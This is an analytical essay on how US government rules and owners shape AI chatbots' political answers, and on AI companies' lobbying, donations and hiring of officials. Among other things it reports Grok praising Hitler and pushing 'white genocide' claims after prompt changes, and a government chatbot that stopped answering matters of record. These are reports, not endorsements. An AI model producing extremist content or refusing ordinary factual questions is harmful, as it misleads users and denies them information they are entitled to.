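The Pentagon and Anthropic fought over what the military could do with Claude. The administration also has rules about what the models the government buys may say, beginning with a July 2025 order against "woke AI". People who favour more distance between AI companies and the government worry that such pressure will slant the answers everyone gets. The order's supporters reply that the answers were already slanted to the left.

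Several owners and governments have changed AI models' answers, but it is much harder to tell whether American officials have changed the answers the public gets.

### How a slant gets into a model

A developer first trains a model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, much of it from the web. If most of the text about a policy approves of it, the model learns that approving words usually follow the policy's name. The developer chooses the text, but a government that censors the web can affect which text is available.

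People then compare pairs of the model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. A small majority of these raters can have a large effect. Suppose 60 percent prefer an answer in favour of rent control and 40 percent prefer one against it. A common method scores the first answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), and training balances that score against a penalty for departing from the original model. If the original model gave both answers equally often and the penalty has a weight of 0.1, the odds of the first answer become (0.6/0.4)^(1/0.1), or about 58 to 1, so the model gives that answer about 98 percent of the time.

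Developers also write rules for how a model should behave and train it to follow them. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions*, Anthropic rewards Claude for answers the company considers neutral, and its material includes a line about respecting "the importance of traditional values and institutions".

A company can also change a chatbot's answers without training the model again. It can write a system prompt, which is a set of hidden instructions that goes with every conversation, or add a filter, which is separate software that blocks certain questions or answers. Many chatbots also look up documents before they answer, so whoever picks the documents has some control over the answer.

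| Route | Who can change it | How quickly | Could outsiders notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | The developer, or a government that censors what people publish | Months | Hardly |
| Human ratings | The developer, by choosing and instructing the raters | Weeks | Only from the answers |
| Written rules | The developer, or a government through laws and contracts | Weeks or months | Yes, if the developer publishes them |
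| System prompt | The developer, or a customer that builds a product on the model | Minutes | Yes, if someone publishes or leaks it |
| Filters | The developer or such a customer | Hours | Often, because the refusals all sound alike |
| Documents the chatbot looks up | The developer or such a customer | Hours | Yes, if the chatbot cites them |

A government that builds its own chatbot on a company's model can write the system prompt, set the filters and choose the documents the chatbot draws on. But it has to persuade or compel the developer to change how the model is trained.

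### What the "woke AI" order requires

Trump signed the order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on 23 July 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). It directs agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, bars it from manipulating its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

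The neutrality principle allows some partisan slant. It bars developers from "intentionally" building in partisan judgements, so it seems not to cover slant that a model picks up by accident from its training text. Developers may build in a partisan judgement if the user asks for it or can easily find out about it. A company could therefore argue that a slanted model complies as long as the company publishes the instructions that slant it.

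The budget director, Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies how to apply the order. They must ask every seller for four things:

- its acceptable use policy;
- a summary document about the model, such as a model card;
- guides for users;
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles.

For some uses, an agency may ask for more, including system prompts, bias test results, and any changes the developer made to satisfy a foreign government. But the guidance sets no test that a model must pass. In Lawfare in March 2026, Merve Hickok criticised the guidance for letting sellers evaluate themselves and for being lenient on existing contracts.

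The order and the guidance bind agencies directly and reach companies only through contracts. An agency can end a contract if the seller refuses to correct a violation, and the order makes the seller pay for removing the model. Neither document covers what a company sells to the public, but a company that does not want to maintain two versions of its model might make the same changes to the public one.

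| Document | Who has to follow it | What it adds | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's order, July 2025 | Agencies buying language models | The two principles and the penalties | In force |
| Budget office guidance, December 2025 | The same agencies, except for national security systems | The list of documents to request | Expires in December 2027 unless the budget director extends it |
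| General Services Administration (GSA) clause, autumn 2026 | Companies selling language models under GSA contracts | Government tests for bias | Effective 19 October 2026, with formal rulemaking to follow |
| Pentagon guidance, October 2026 | Defence purchasing staff, and contractors through their contracts | Standard wording and a deadline for answering complaints | In use, though each branch may adapt the wording |

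The Pentagon's purchasing office said in a 20 October memo that compliance is mandatory, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026). Contractors have 15 business days to respond if the Pentagon complains about a model's answer, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*.

The GSA, which arranges purchases for much of the government, started with stricter terms. ExecutiveGov's *GSA Issues Draft AI Contract Terms* describes a March 2026 draft that required companies to ensure their systems didn't intentionally encode partisan judgements. The Business Software Alliance, which represents Microsoft and OpenAI among others, called the proposed terms unworkable. It pointed out that nobody can promise perfect accuracy because language models produce probable answers, and it asked for a standard of commercially reasonable efforts,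 according to *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026) from the Taiwanese news service 商傳媒.

The final clause comes close to that. According to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, it requires companies to use "reasonable efforts" to make their models accurate and objective, and it no longer bans partisan judgements. If the government ends a contract because of a violation, the company pays removal costs only up to 25 percent of the affected order's value, or $2.5 million on a $10 million order.

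But the clause also lets the government test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend its use at any time. The previous draft allowed suspension only until the company fixed the problem. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reports that Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worried that officials could call any content they disliked ideological. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the shorter clause still left some room for political abuse, but less than the drafts had.

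I think McSherry's worry is the more serious one for the companies. They can plan around a clear rule, even a strict one, but when nobody has defined a test's central term, the easiest way to be safe is to guess what the officials in charge would like.

### Did models already lean left?

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) presents the executive order as protection against answers that put ideology before accuracy. According to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025), Trump said when he signed it that Americans didn't want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, and he invited all American companies to reject it. His appeal covered all their products, although the order applies only to what the government buys.

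The order gives three examples. One model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in its pictures. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other groups. A third said a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The first is plainly Google's Gemini, which produced such pictures in February 2024 until Google stopped it from generating images of people. Google's attempt to make the pictures more diverse had made them less accurate, so the administration has a point. But three anecdotes can't show how models lean in general, and all three involve a slant in the same direction.

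Better evidence appeared two months before the order. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Westwood, Grimmer and Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models and had about 10,000 Americans judge the answers. On 18 of the questions, people thought nearly all the models leaned left. Both Republicans and Democrats saw a slant, though Republicans saw a stronger one. OpenAI's models were rated the most slanted, followed by xAI's, even though Musk had promised an alternative to woke AI. Google's were rated among the least slanted. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, people saw less slant in the answers.

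*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) suggests that some of the political lean in AI models came from training on human ratings. It compared models' answers to about 1,500 poll questions with those of 60 groups of Americans. Models trained only on text answered most like people with moderate views and lower incomes. OpenAI models also trained on human ratings answered more like people who were liberal, educated and well off. This fits the idea that a fairly small group of raters can change a model's answers a lot.

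The main reason for caution is that the result depends on how researchers ask. Röttger and colleagues (2024) showed in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* that models often gave different answers when they could write freely than when they had to pick from fixed options, and that small changes in wording also affected the answers. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall avoided the first problem by using written answers, but they measured how slanted people perceived those answers to be. If the evidence on a question favours the left, an accurate answer will look slanted to many readers.

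A year after the order, the models the public uses still seemed to lean left. In 2026 The Washington Post tested leading chatbots on about 29 sensitive topics. According to 商傳媒's summary, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments on almost all of them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 argued only the left's side 43 percent of the time, presented both sides 47 percent of the time, and never argued only the right's. Someone had to decide which arguments counted as left-leaning, but it would take many labeling mistakes to explain results this lopsided.

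Republicans also suspect that Biden's officials helped cause the lean. In March 2025 Jim Jordan, who chaired the House Judiciary Committee, asked 16 technology companies for their communications with the Biden administration about censoring AI. Biden's October 2023 order on AI had directed agencies to guard against discrimination by algorithms, and Trump's order treats some of the ideas behind that work as ideology. But the study by Santurkar and colleagues had found a liberal lean in OpenAI's models months before Biden signed his order.

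### What the companies' own tests measure

OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political bias in late 2025, a few months after the order. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* used about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with slants that ran from liberal to conservative. A model then scored the answers for five kinds of bias:

- stating a political opinion as its own;
- covering only one side;
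- whipping up the user's feelings;
- dismissing the user's view;
- refusing without good reason.

OpenAI found that its models stayed nearly objective when prompts were neutral or slightly slanted, but showed moderate bias when prompts were emotionally charged. GPT-5 scored 30 percent better than earlier models, according to Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025). The Decoder noted that strongly liberal prompts still drew more bias than strongly conservative ones, though the gap was smaller in GPT-5.

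Anthropic tested whether AI models treat opposite requests alike. For example, it might ask a model for one essay in favour of stricter gun laws and another against them, then check whether the two were equally good. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) covers six models, and *Anthropic Releases New Evaluation Showing Claude’s Political Even-Handedness*, an AI News report, puts the number of paired prompts at 1,350. Gemini 2.5 Pro treated both sides evenly 97 percent of the time, Grok 4 96 percent, Claude Opus 4.1 95 percent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94 percent, GPT-5 89 percent and Meta's Llama 4 66 percent.

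The top scores are too close to rank with much confidence. If each pair is simply pass or fail, the standard error of the difference between Grok and Claude Opus is about 0.8 points, so a one-point gap could easily be chance. The gap between Llama 4 and the others is far too big to be chance, but it depends partly on the grader, which was Claude itself. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 regraded 250 of the prompts, and that the two graders disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer was polite but didn't do what the user had asked. I find Claude's stricter grading more sensible there, though Anthropic has a conflict of interest in judging this because its own model was being compared.

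These scores seem to conflict with The Washington Post's result probably because the two tests asked different kinds of questions, though the Post also tested newer models. A model that writes two equally good essays on opposing sides of gun laws passes Anthropic's test. The same model might give only the arguments in favour when someone asks whether the country should have stricter gun laws, and far more users ask that kind of question than ask for two opposing essays.

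### Neutrality, balance and accuracy

A neutral answer takes no side, a balanced one gives the main sides similar space and care, and an accurate one states what the evidence supports. People often use these words interchangeably, which does little harm on many questions. For example, a model asked whether abortion should be legal can be all three by setting out both moral positions fairly, getting the facts right and leaving the judgement to the user.

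Neutral, balanced and accurate models would respond differently when asked whether fraud changed the result of the 2020 presidential election. A neutral model would decline to judge, and a balanced one would present Trump's claim and the case against it at equal length. An accurate one would answer no, because courts, state officials and Trump's own attorney general found no fraud on a scale that could have changed the outcome.

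Trump's order requires both truth and neutrality but doesn't rank them. An agency could complain about the accurate answer because it takes a side, or about the neutral one because it withholds a fact. Officials would have to choose between the two answers, and they work for a president with a strong view on the matter.

In *The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Has an Ideology*, Smith (2026) objects that the administration treats its own views as neutral and other people's attempts to reduce bias as ideological. She cites a hospital algorithm that gave Black patients half the care of equally sick white patients. Fixing such an error would make the system more accurate about who is ill. But the order lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" as parts of DEI, so a cautious company might worry about how officials would see a similar fix in a language model.

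Smith is right about that risk, but Google's pictures of Black Vikings show that corrections for bias can also introduce errors. One can check the patients' records or the history books to see whether a correction helped, and this would be a better standard for a contract than whether an idea belongs to DEI. Smith also points out that the administration warned in its March 2026 policy framework against coercing AI providers to change content for ideological reasons, a warning that could apply to its own purchasing rules.

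### The government's own chatbot

On 29 September 2026 Trump launched America.gov, a chatbot that uses official government sources to answer questions. FedScoop's *Trump launches AI-fueled America.gov in bid to tie government services together* reports that, according to its design chief, the chatbot runs on Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. Google confirmed its involvement, but Grok's maker had made no announcement when Engadget's *There's now an official US government AI chatbot* was published.

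The government chatbot soon contradicted the president. According to Cameron's *Trump launches government chatbot that contradicts some of his claims*, it answered that Americans pay for his tariffs, that consumer prices weren't falling and that there was very little voter fraud. Its answers also supported his claims when an official source did, for instance on the name "Gulf of America". The White House replied that the president had been clear about the 2020 election and tariffs, and that it would keep updating the site.

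A day later the chatbot no longer answered whether there had been widespread fraud in 2020, replying instead that it didn't provide political commentary. The New Republic's *Trump Reprograms Government AI Chatbot to Stop Fact-Checking His Lies* lists other questions the chatbot stopped answering, including how many people would lose Medicaid coverage under Trump's 2025 budget law. At first it had cited an official estimate that 10.4 million people would lose health insurance by 2034.

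The reports differ on the details. Business Today's *Trump launches redesigned America.gov with AI chatbot* reports that the chatbot first refused to answer questions during the launch, and that it wouldn't confirm whether Trump had been impeached. The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) found that the chatbot still debunked some of his other claims. So either the change was partial, or whoever made it missed some topics.

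Nobody has said publicly who changed the chatbot or why. The new replies had almost the same wording and appeared within about a day, which suggests a new system prompt or filter, since retraining would take much longer. The change may have been innocent, because a site for passports and benefits might reasonably avoid campaign questions, and its designers may not have expected so many. That explanation fits less well for the questions about whether a president was impeached, which is a matter of record, and how a law affects Medicaid, which people might well ask a benefits website.

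The chatbot went from accuracy to something like neutrality, as those terms are used above, on questions where its accurate answers had embarrassed the president. This is the clearest American case of a government product changing its political answers, but it doesn't show that officials pressed Google or xAI to do anything. The agencies that run America.gov could have made the change without either company, and in that case people who use Gemini elsewhere would not be affected.

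### What an owner can do: Grok

Grok's owner, Elon Musk, has strong political views, but no one has shown that an official requested the changes behind the Grok cases of 2025. In February, users found that Grok's system prompt contained an instruction to ignore sources claiming that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. xAI blamed an employee and removed the instruction. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt and began publishing its prompts.

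In July, after Musk had complained that Grok relied too much on mainstream sources, xAI instructed the model not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. Within days Grok was posting praise of Hitler on X, Musk's social network. xAI deleted the instruction and apologised. In its full explanation, xAI also blamed a code change that made Grok imitate extremist posts by users.

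A New York Times analysis, *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image* (2025), tested versions of Grok on 41 political questions. By 11 July, more than half of the answers were further to the right than in May. About a third had moved left, mostly on social issues. Musk could evidently move Grok in the direction he wanted, but not precisely.

Six days after Grok's posts praising Hitler, the Pentagon announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, the same ceiling as for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Trump's order came nine days later, and none of its examples resembled Grok's posts. Officials presumably negotiated the contract before the posts, so the timing may be coincidental. But Grok would have been an obvious example if the administration had applied its two principles evenly.

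### What a state can do: Chinese models

China's rules show how far a government can go if it can use every route to influence what a model says. Since 2023, companies that offer chatbots to the Chinese public have had to uphold "core socialist values" and pass a security assessment. Under a technical standard from February 2024, developers must keep at least 500 test questions that the model should refuse, and it has to refuse at least 95 percent of them. To stop developers from passing by having the model refuse everything, the standard also requires at least 500 questions on topics such as politics and history that it should answer, and it may refuse no more than 5 percent of those.

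*Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) tested Chinese and American models on 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek's model and Baidu's chatbot refused about a third, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused fewer than 3 percent. CAISI found in 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government claims as American models did. DeepSeek's models also avoid some of these subjects when downloaded and run without the company's filters, so part of the censorship is in the models themselves.

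In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl and colleagues looked at a wider range of countries and opinions. They asked 19 models to describe nearly 4,000 political figures in the six official UN languages, then rate how favourable each description was. Models from different regions judged the same people differently. American models also differed among themselves, especially on progressive values, and a single model's judgements varied with the language of the question. The variation by language makes it hard to attribute all the differences to the companies' choices, since a model can pick up opinions common in Chinese or Arabic text without anyone at the company intending it.

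The American rules are much weaker than the Chinese ones. A company can sell the public a model that fails the government's bias tests, and it can sue the government. But the Chinese standard specifies how many refusals developers need, which is more precise than the American phrase "unsolicited ideological content."

### Why comparing models before and after the order doesn't work

Comparing models from before and after July 2025 would not isolate the order's effect. Each new model comes with new training text, raters and methods, and companies also respond to customers, journalists and one another. In April 2025, three months before the order, Meta said that leading models had historically leaned left and that it wanted to remove this bias from Llama 4.

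The 30 percent drop in bias that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 in October 2025 is hard to attribute to the order. OpenAI released the model on 7 August, 15 days after Trump signed the order, so nearly all of the training must have come first. OpenAI might have anticipated the order, or it might have wanted to stop its models from flattering users, which was causing it trouble at the time for largely non-political reasons. Fortune (2025) reported that by November the new purchasing rules and complaints about bias were both business risks for AI companies, and a single comparison can't separate their effects.

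Before-and-after tests work much better over a day than over a year, because the underlying model is less likely to change. America.gov's chatbot gave different answers to the same question on 29 September and the next day. Its underlying models, Gemini and Grok, were not replaced overnight, so a change to the chatbot's settings was by far the most likely cause. Researchers can also isolate the effect of changes to Grok's published prompts by running the same model with the old instructions and then the new ones.

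### Two better tests

A researcher could compare the version of a model that federal agencies use with the one the public gets. Both would get the same questions on the same day, thousands of times, and Republican and Democratic raters would judge the answers without knowing which version wrote them. The raters should score accuracy, balance and refusals separately, since otherwise a version that refuses every hard question might look neutral. Some of the questions should have nothing to do with American politics. If the two versions differ just as much on chemistry or Belgian elections, the cause is probably a general difference, such as an older model or a more formal prompt.

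This test requires the government's help, because outsiders can't log in to most federal systems. The GSA clause gives officials the right to run such tests themselves, and they could publish the questions and results. Companies must also tell the government within seven days if a change materially increases a model's bias, so agencies should gradually build a record of when such changes happened.

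The test compares federal and public versions of a model, so it would find nothing if a company changed the model for all its customers to please the government. People who want distance between AI companies and the government fear that case most.

A comparison between companies could catch that. It would set companies that sell to the government against developers that don't, and ask whether the first group's answers moved more after the order:

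effect = (contractors after − contractors before) − (others after − others before)

Suppose the share of left-leaning answers fell from 60 to 48 percent among contractors and from 58 to 51 percent among other companies. The other companies' 7-point drop would count as the general trend, and the remaining 5 points of the contractors' 12-point drop would be the estimated effect of selling to the government.

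The calculation assumes the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, which is doubtful. Nearly every large American developer sells to the government or would like to, and a company hoping for its first contract may be as eager to please as one that already has a contract. Mistral, a French company, could serve as a comparison, but it must consider European customers and rules. Anthropic, which lost much of its federal business in February 2026, could be another, but it was also under more political pressure than any of its rivals.

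There are also very few companies to compare. With four contractors and three other companies, there are only 35 ways to pick four of the seven. Even if the four contractors moved furthest to the right, chance alone would produce that result one time in 35, and asking the models more questions wouldn't change that. Contract dates would help more. If the companies signed their first contracts with the new terms in different months, and each company's answers moved shortly after it signed, a general trend would be a much less likely explanation. Researchers would need answers from the old models to check this, and companies routinely retire those models, so someone should be saving the answers now.

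## How much do the companies shape government policy?

AI companies also put pressure on the government. They hire lobbyists and former officials, and some of their executives give large sums to politicians. People who favour more distance between the companies and the government fear that this leads to regulatory capture. The companies' spending and the decisions that pleased them are easy to document, but it is much harder to show that the spending caused the decisions.

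### How capture works

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. A government can subsidise an industry, fix its prices or keep new competitors out, and companies will pay to get such favours. The public tends to lose because each person has so little at stake. Suppose a rule brings five companies $1 billion a year between them and costs 130 million households $10 each. The households lose $1.3 billion, more than the companies gain. But each company gains $200 million a year, enough to justify lobbying for the rule, while hiring a lobbyist to oppose it would cost a household far more than $10.

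Stigler argued that companies want regulation because it keeps rivals out. An industry can also capture a government by persuading it to write weak rules or none, so people can complain of capture whether they think AI has too much regulation or too little.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives reasons to expect regulatory capture in AI. The technology changes quickly, a few companies have most of the resources, and officials know less than the companies they regulate. When officials realise this, they ask for expert advice, often from those same companies.

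For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how companies influence policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems officials work on. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, such as lobbying, and nine mentioned information management, because companies can choose what to tell officials. The counts reflect which methods worried the experts, and those may not be the methods that work.

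A government without its own experts also depends on industry staff. The Biden administration hired more than 200 AI specialists, but most were gone by April 2025, according to *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden* (Bennett, TIME, 2025).

In July 2026 the White House gave the frontier companies its draft testing standards and asked for their comments (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The public still hadn't seen a draft by the end of the month. Officials had a good reason to consult the companies, since the companies would be applying the standards voluntarily. But without a public draft, outside experts couldn't point out specific tests they thought were too easy.

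### Lobbying

Anthropic's federal lobbying spending rose from $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to $1.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). OpenAI's rose from $560,000 to $1 million over the same period. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, while Nvidia reported $2.15 million under a different accounting method, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026).

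Older technology companies still spend more on lobbying. Meta spent $7.1 million in the first quarter of 2026. Fortune (2026) counted 307 lobbyists working for Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI that quarter, more than one for every two members of Congress.

These are small amounts for such large companies. Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of $65 billion by the end of July, and $2.11 million is about 0.013 percent of a quarter's revenue at that rate. The same share of an $80,000 household income would be about $10 a year. The totals are therefore a poor measure of how much a policy is worth to a company.

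Adding up the industry's lobbying can also mislead, because companies sometimes lobby against one another. Anthropic and Nvidia both reported lobbying on export controls, which Anthropic wants to tighten and Nvidia wants to loosen. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) notes that a filing lists the subjects but not which side a company took or whether it succeeded. Some lobbying is also a reaction to trouble. Anthropic's spending jumped in the quarter when the Pentagon turned against it.

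### Gifts to the president's causes

Meta, Amazon, Google and Nvidia each gave $1 million to Trump's 2025 inauguration fund, and Altman gave $1 million of his own money. In September 2025 Google's YouTube settled a lawsuit that Trump had brought over his suspended account, and $22 million of the settlement went towards a new White House ballroom. The White House's list of ballroom donors that October included Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

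Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it doesn't coordinate with a candidate. This money is much more closely connected to the executive branch than donations to congressional candidates are.

But donors still faced government scrutiny. Trump's Justice Department kept asking a court to break up Google's advertising business, although the judge refused (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In October the Federal Trade Commission subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about their recent security incidents (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Of the two companies, only OpenAI has a president who is a major Trump donor. The gifts may still have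 bought access, or protection from harsher treatment, but neither would leave much of a public record.

### Rival super PACs in the midterms

Two networks funded largely by people in the AI industry fought over regulation in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future wants light national rules that override state laws. Its backers include the Brockmans and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First wants stricter rules, and its affiliate Public First Action had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

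Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of the 48 congressional candidates it backed won, according to NDTV Profit. Public First spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won. Leading the Future's higher success rate doesn't show that its money was more effective, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. If 38 of the 48 were certain to win anyway, the group won only three of the other ten races. Both networks spent mostly on primaries. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) summarises an analysis by The Intercept, which found that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October.

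Leading the Future's best-known success was the defeat of Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, in a Democratic primary for Congress in June. It spent $8 million against him, while Public First spent $15 million to help him. The victory cost Leading the Future a further $25 million donation, which Brockman cancelled because OpenAI employees objected so strongly. In Florida, Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor and then publicly supported state AI rules.

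Spending can still work if a donor only wants to prevent a law. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and a single senator can usually block an attempt to pass one quickly by unanimous consent. A group that opposes regulation therefore needs far fewer senators on its side than a group that wants it.

### Who hires whom

OpenAI has hired 22 former senior officials from the Biden administration and Anthropic has hired 14, according to the Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against such moves. It counts more than 100 across the industry, including at large companies such as Amazon. One of them, Elizabeth Kelly, was the first director of the AI Safety Institute and led it when it signed its testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. She joined Anthropic in 2025.

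The companies recruit Republicans too. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, went to OpenAI to lead a team working on its AI policy and internal governance, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026). Anthropic put Chris Liddell, a White House official in Trump's first term, on its board. As a Democratic victory in Congress became more likely, OpenAI hired Jessica Schumer, a former Obama official and the daughter of the Senate's Democratic leader, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI hires Chuck Schumer's daughter as lead government outreach during regulatory talks*.

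An official who hopes for a job at a company may go easier on it while still in government. By hiring the official, the company gains someone who knows how an agency makes decisions and whom to call there. But hiring from one party can anger the other. The Information reported that Anthropic's hiring of Biden staff had aggravated Trump officials who worked on AI. Former officials also don't seem to bring reliable influence, since Anthropic had 14 of them and an export order still took two of its models offline.

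Some officials and advisers also bring the industry's views into government. David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, who shaped the White House's AI policy in 2025, both came from venture capital. As the two men stepped back, an aide who had worked with them kept pushing to override state laws, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Andreessen advises Trump on science and technology and helps fund Leading the Future.

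The Commerce Department was more cautious about Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher. It chose him to run CAISI, but before Burns had finished the hiring process, it replaced him with Chris Fall, a scientist from Trump's first administration, according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026).

Critics made a similar complaint about Biden's team. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* alleged outside influence on the team's AI work. Ben Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He added that he had joined the government under a law that Trump had also used to hire AI experts.

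### What the companies asked for and what they got

| Request | Who made it | Who disagreed | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override state AI laws | OpenAI and other large companies | Anthropic opposed a ten-year freeze | Trump issued an order, but Congress passed no override |
| Sell more advanced chips to China | Nvidia | Anthropic wanted tighter controls | Approved in December 2025, with no approved chips shipped by May 2026 |
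| Speed up permits for data centres and power | OpenAI, Anthropic and others | No frontier company | Trump ordered faster federal permits, but local opposition grew |
| Pass mandatory national safety rules | Anthropic, later joined by OpenAI | The backers of Leading the Future wanted lighter rules | No law |
| Allow training on copyrighted work | OpenAI and Google | Publishers and artists, rather than rival AI companies | The administration agreed, but the courts haven't settled the question |

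In March 2025, OpenAI offered to cooperate voluntarily with the government in return for relief from state regulation. The House passed a ten-year freeze on state AI laws that May, but the Senate rejected it 99–1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). In December, Trump issued an executive order telling agencies to challenge state laws and withhold some federal money. By May 2026, the Justice Department had set up a task force to sue states, but the Commerce Department still hadn't finished the list of laws to target, according to the National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*.

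Since 2025, federal proposals to override state AI laws have come with more conditions. A draft House bill in June 2026 paired a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development with published safety plans, audits every six months and fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). After the Democrats won Congress, one of the draft's two sponsors began reworking a related bill to override only state laws weaker than the federal one.

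Nvidia's request shows that a company can win over the administration and still not get what it wants. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. These included 150,000 for Tencent, which is now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. But Nvidia later halted shipments of its approved chip, the H200, and leaders of both parties in the House now support putting chip restrictions in the annual defence bill.

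On energy, the companies and the administration mostly agreed. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Lutnick told a technology conference that the administration was working on another terawatt of power for data centres (Fortune, 2025). That would nearly double the country's generating capacity, so his remark expressed enthusiasm more than a plan. In July, Trump issued an order to speed up permits. But he can't control whether towns want data centres, and 43 cities voted to restrict them in 2026.

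The companies' clearest failure to shape policy was on binding national rules. Amodei and OpenAI both asked for them in 2026, but in September Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, and the White House settled for a voluntary accord. The companies may have found it easy to ask for rules they didn't expect to get. Some critics told the Associated Press that the appeals were meant to please investors and anticipate a change of political mood, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*. OpenAI's position is harder to interpret because its president was funding a group that wanted lighter rules, though he gave the money personally.

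### Influence or agreement?

A company has influenced a decision only if officials would otherwise have decided differently. A company's success in getting something the president already wanted is therefore weak evidence of influence. For example, if an influential company would succeed with such a request 95 percent of the time and a company with no influence would succeed 80 percent of the time, a success should raise a 50 percent estimate that the company has influence to only 54 percent. For a request the president disliked, the chances of success might be 50 percent with influence and 10 percent without, and a success should raise the same estimate to 83 percent.

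Nvidia very probably changed US policy on chip exports to China. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped the company from selling its H20 chip there. It reversed that decision in July, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, and approved the stronger H200 in December, after months more lobbying by Huang. Trump's orders promoting data centres and limiting state rules are weak evidence of the companies' power, because he wanted both anyway.

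Influence becomes capture only when an official gives up a public interest for a company's sake. Persuading an official that a policy serves the public is an ordinary part of politics, and Huang may have had a good argument. Supporters said the sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, and the government negotiated a share of the revenue.

The Megaspeed case comes closer to that. Commerce Department agents spent months investigating the Singapore company, a major Nvidia customer, for suspected chip smuggling. Then Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. House Democrats are examining whether Nvidia holdings linked to Lutnick's family affected his decisions. A department spokesman said it had followed proper procedure, and handing a possible crime to prosecutors can be normal. The agents' notes would help show whether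 the lawyers influenced the transfer, especially if they show that, before the lawyers called, the agents had planned to keep investigating.

Closeness gave the president influence over Nvidia as well. In August 2025, Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from H20 chip sales in China in return for export licenses. Trump said he had asked Huang for 20% and that Huang had negotiated the share down.

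### The charge that Anthropic trades on fear

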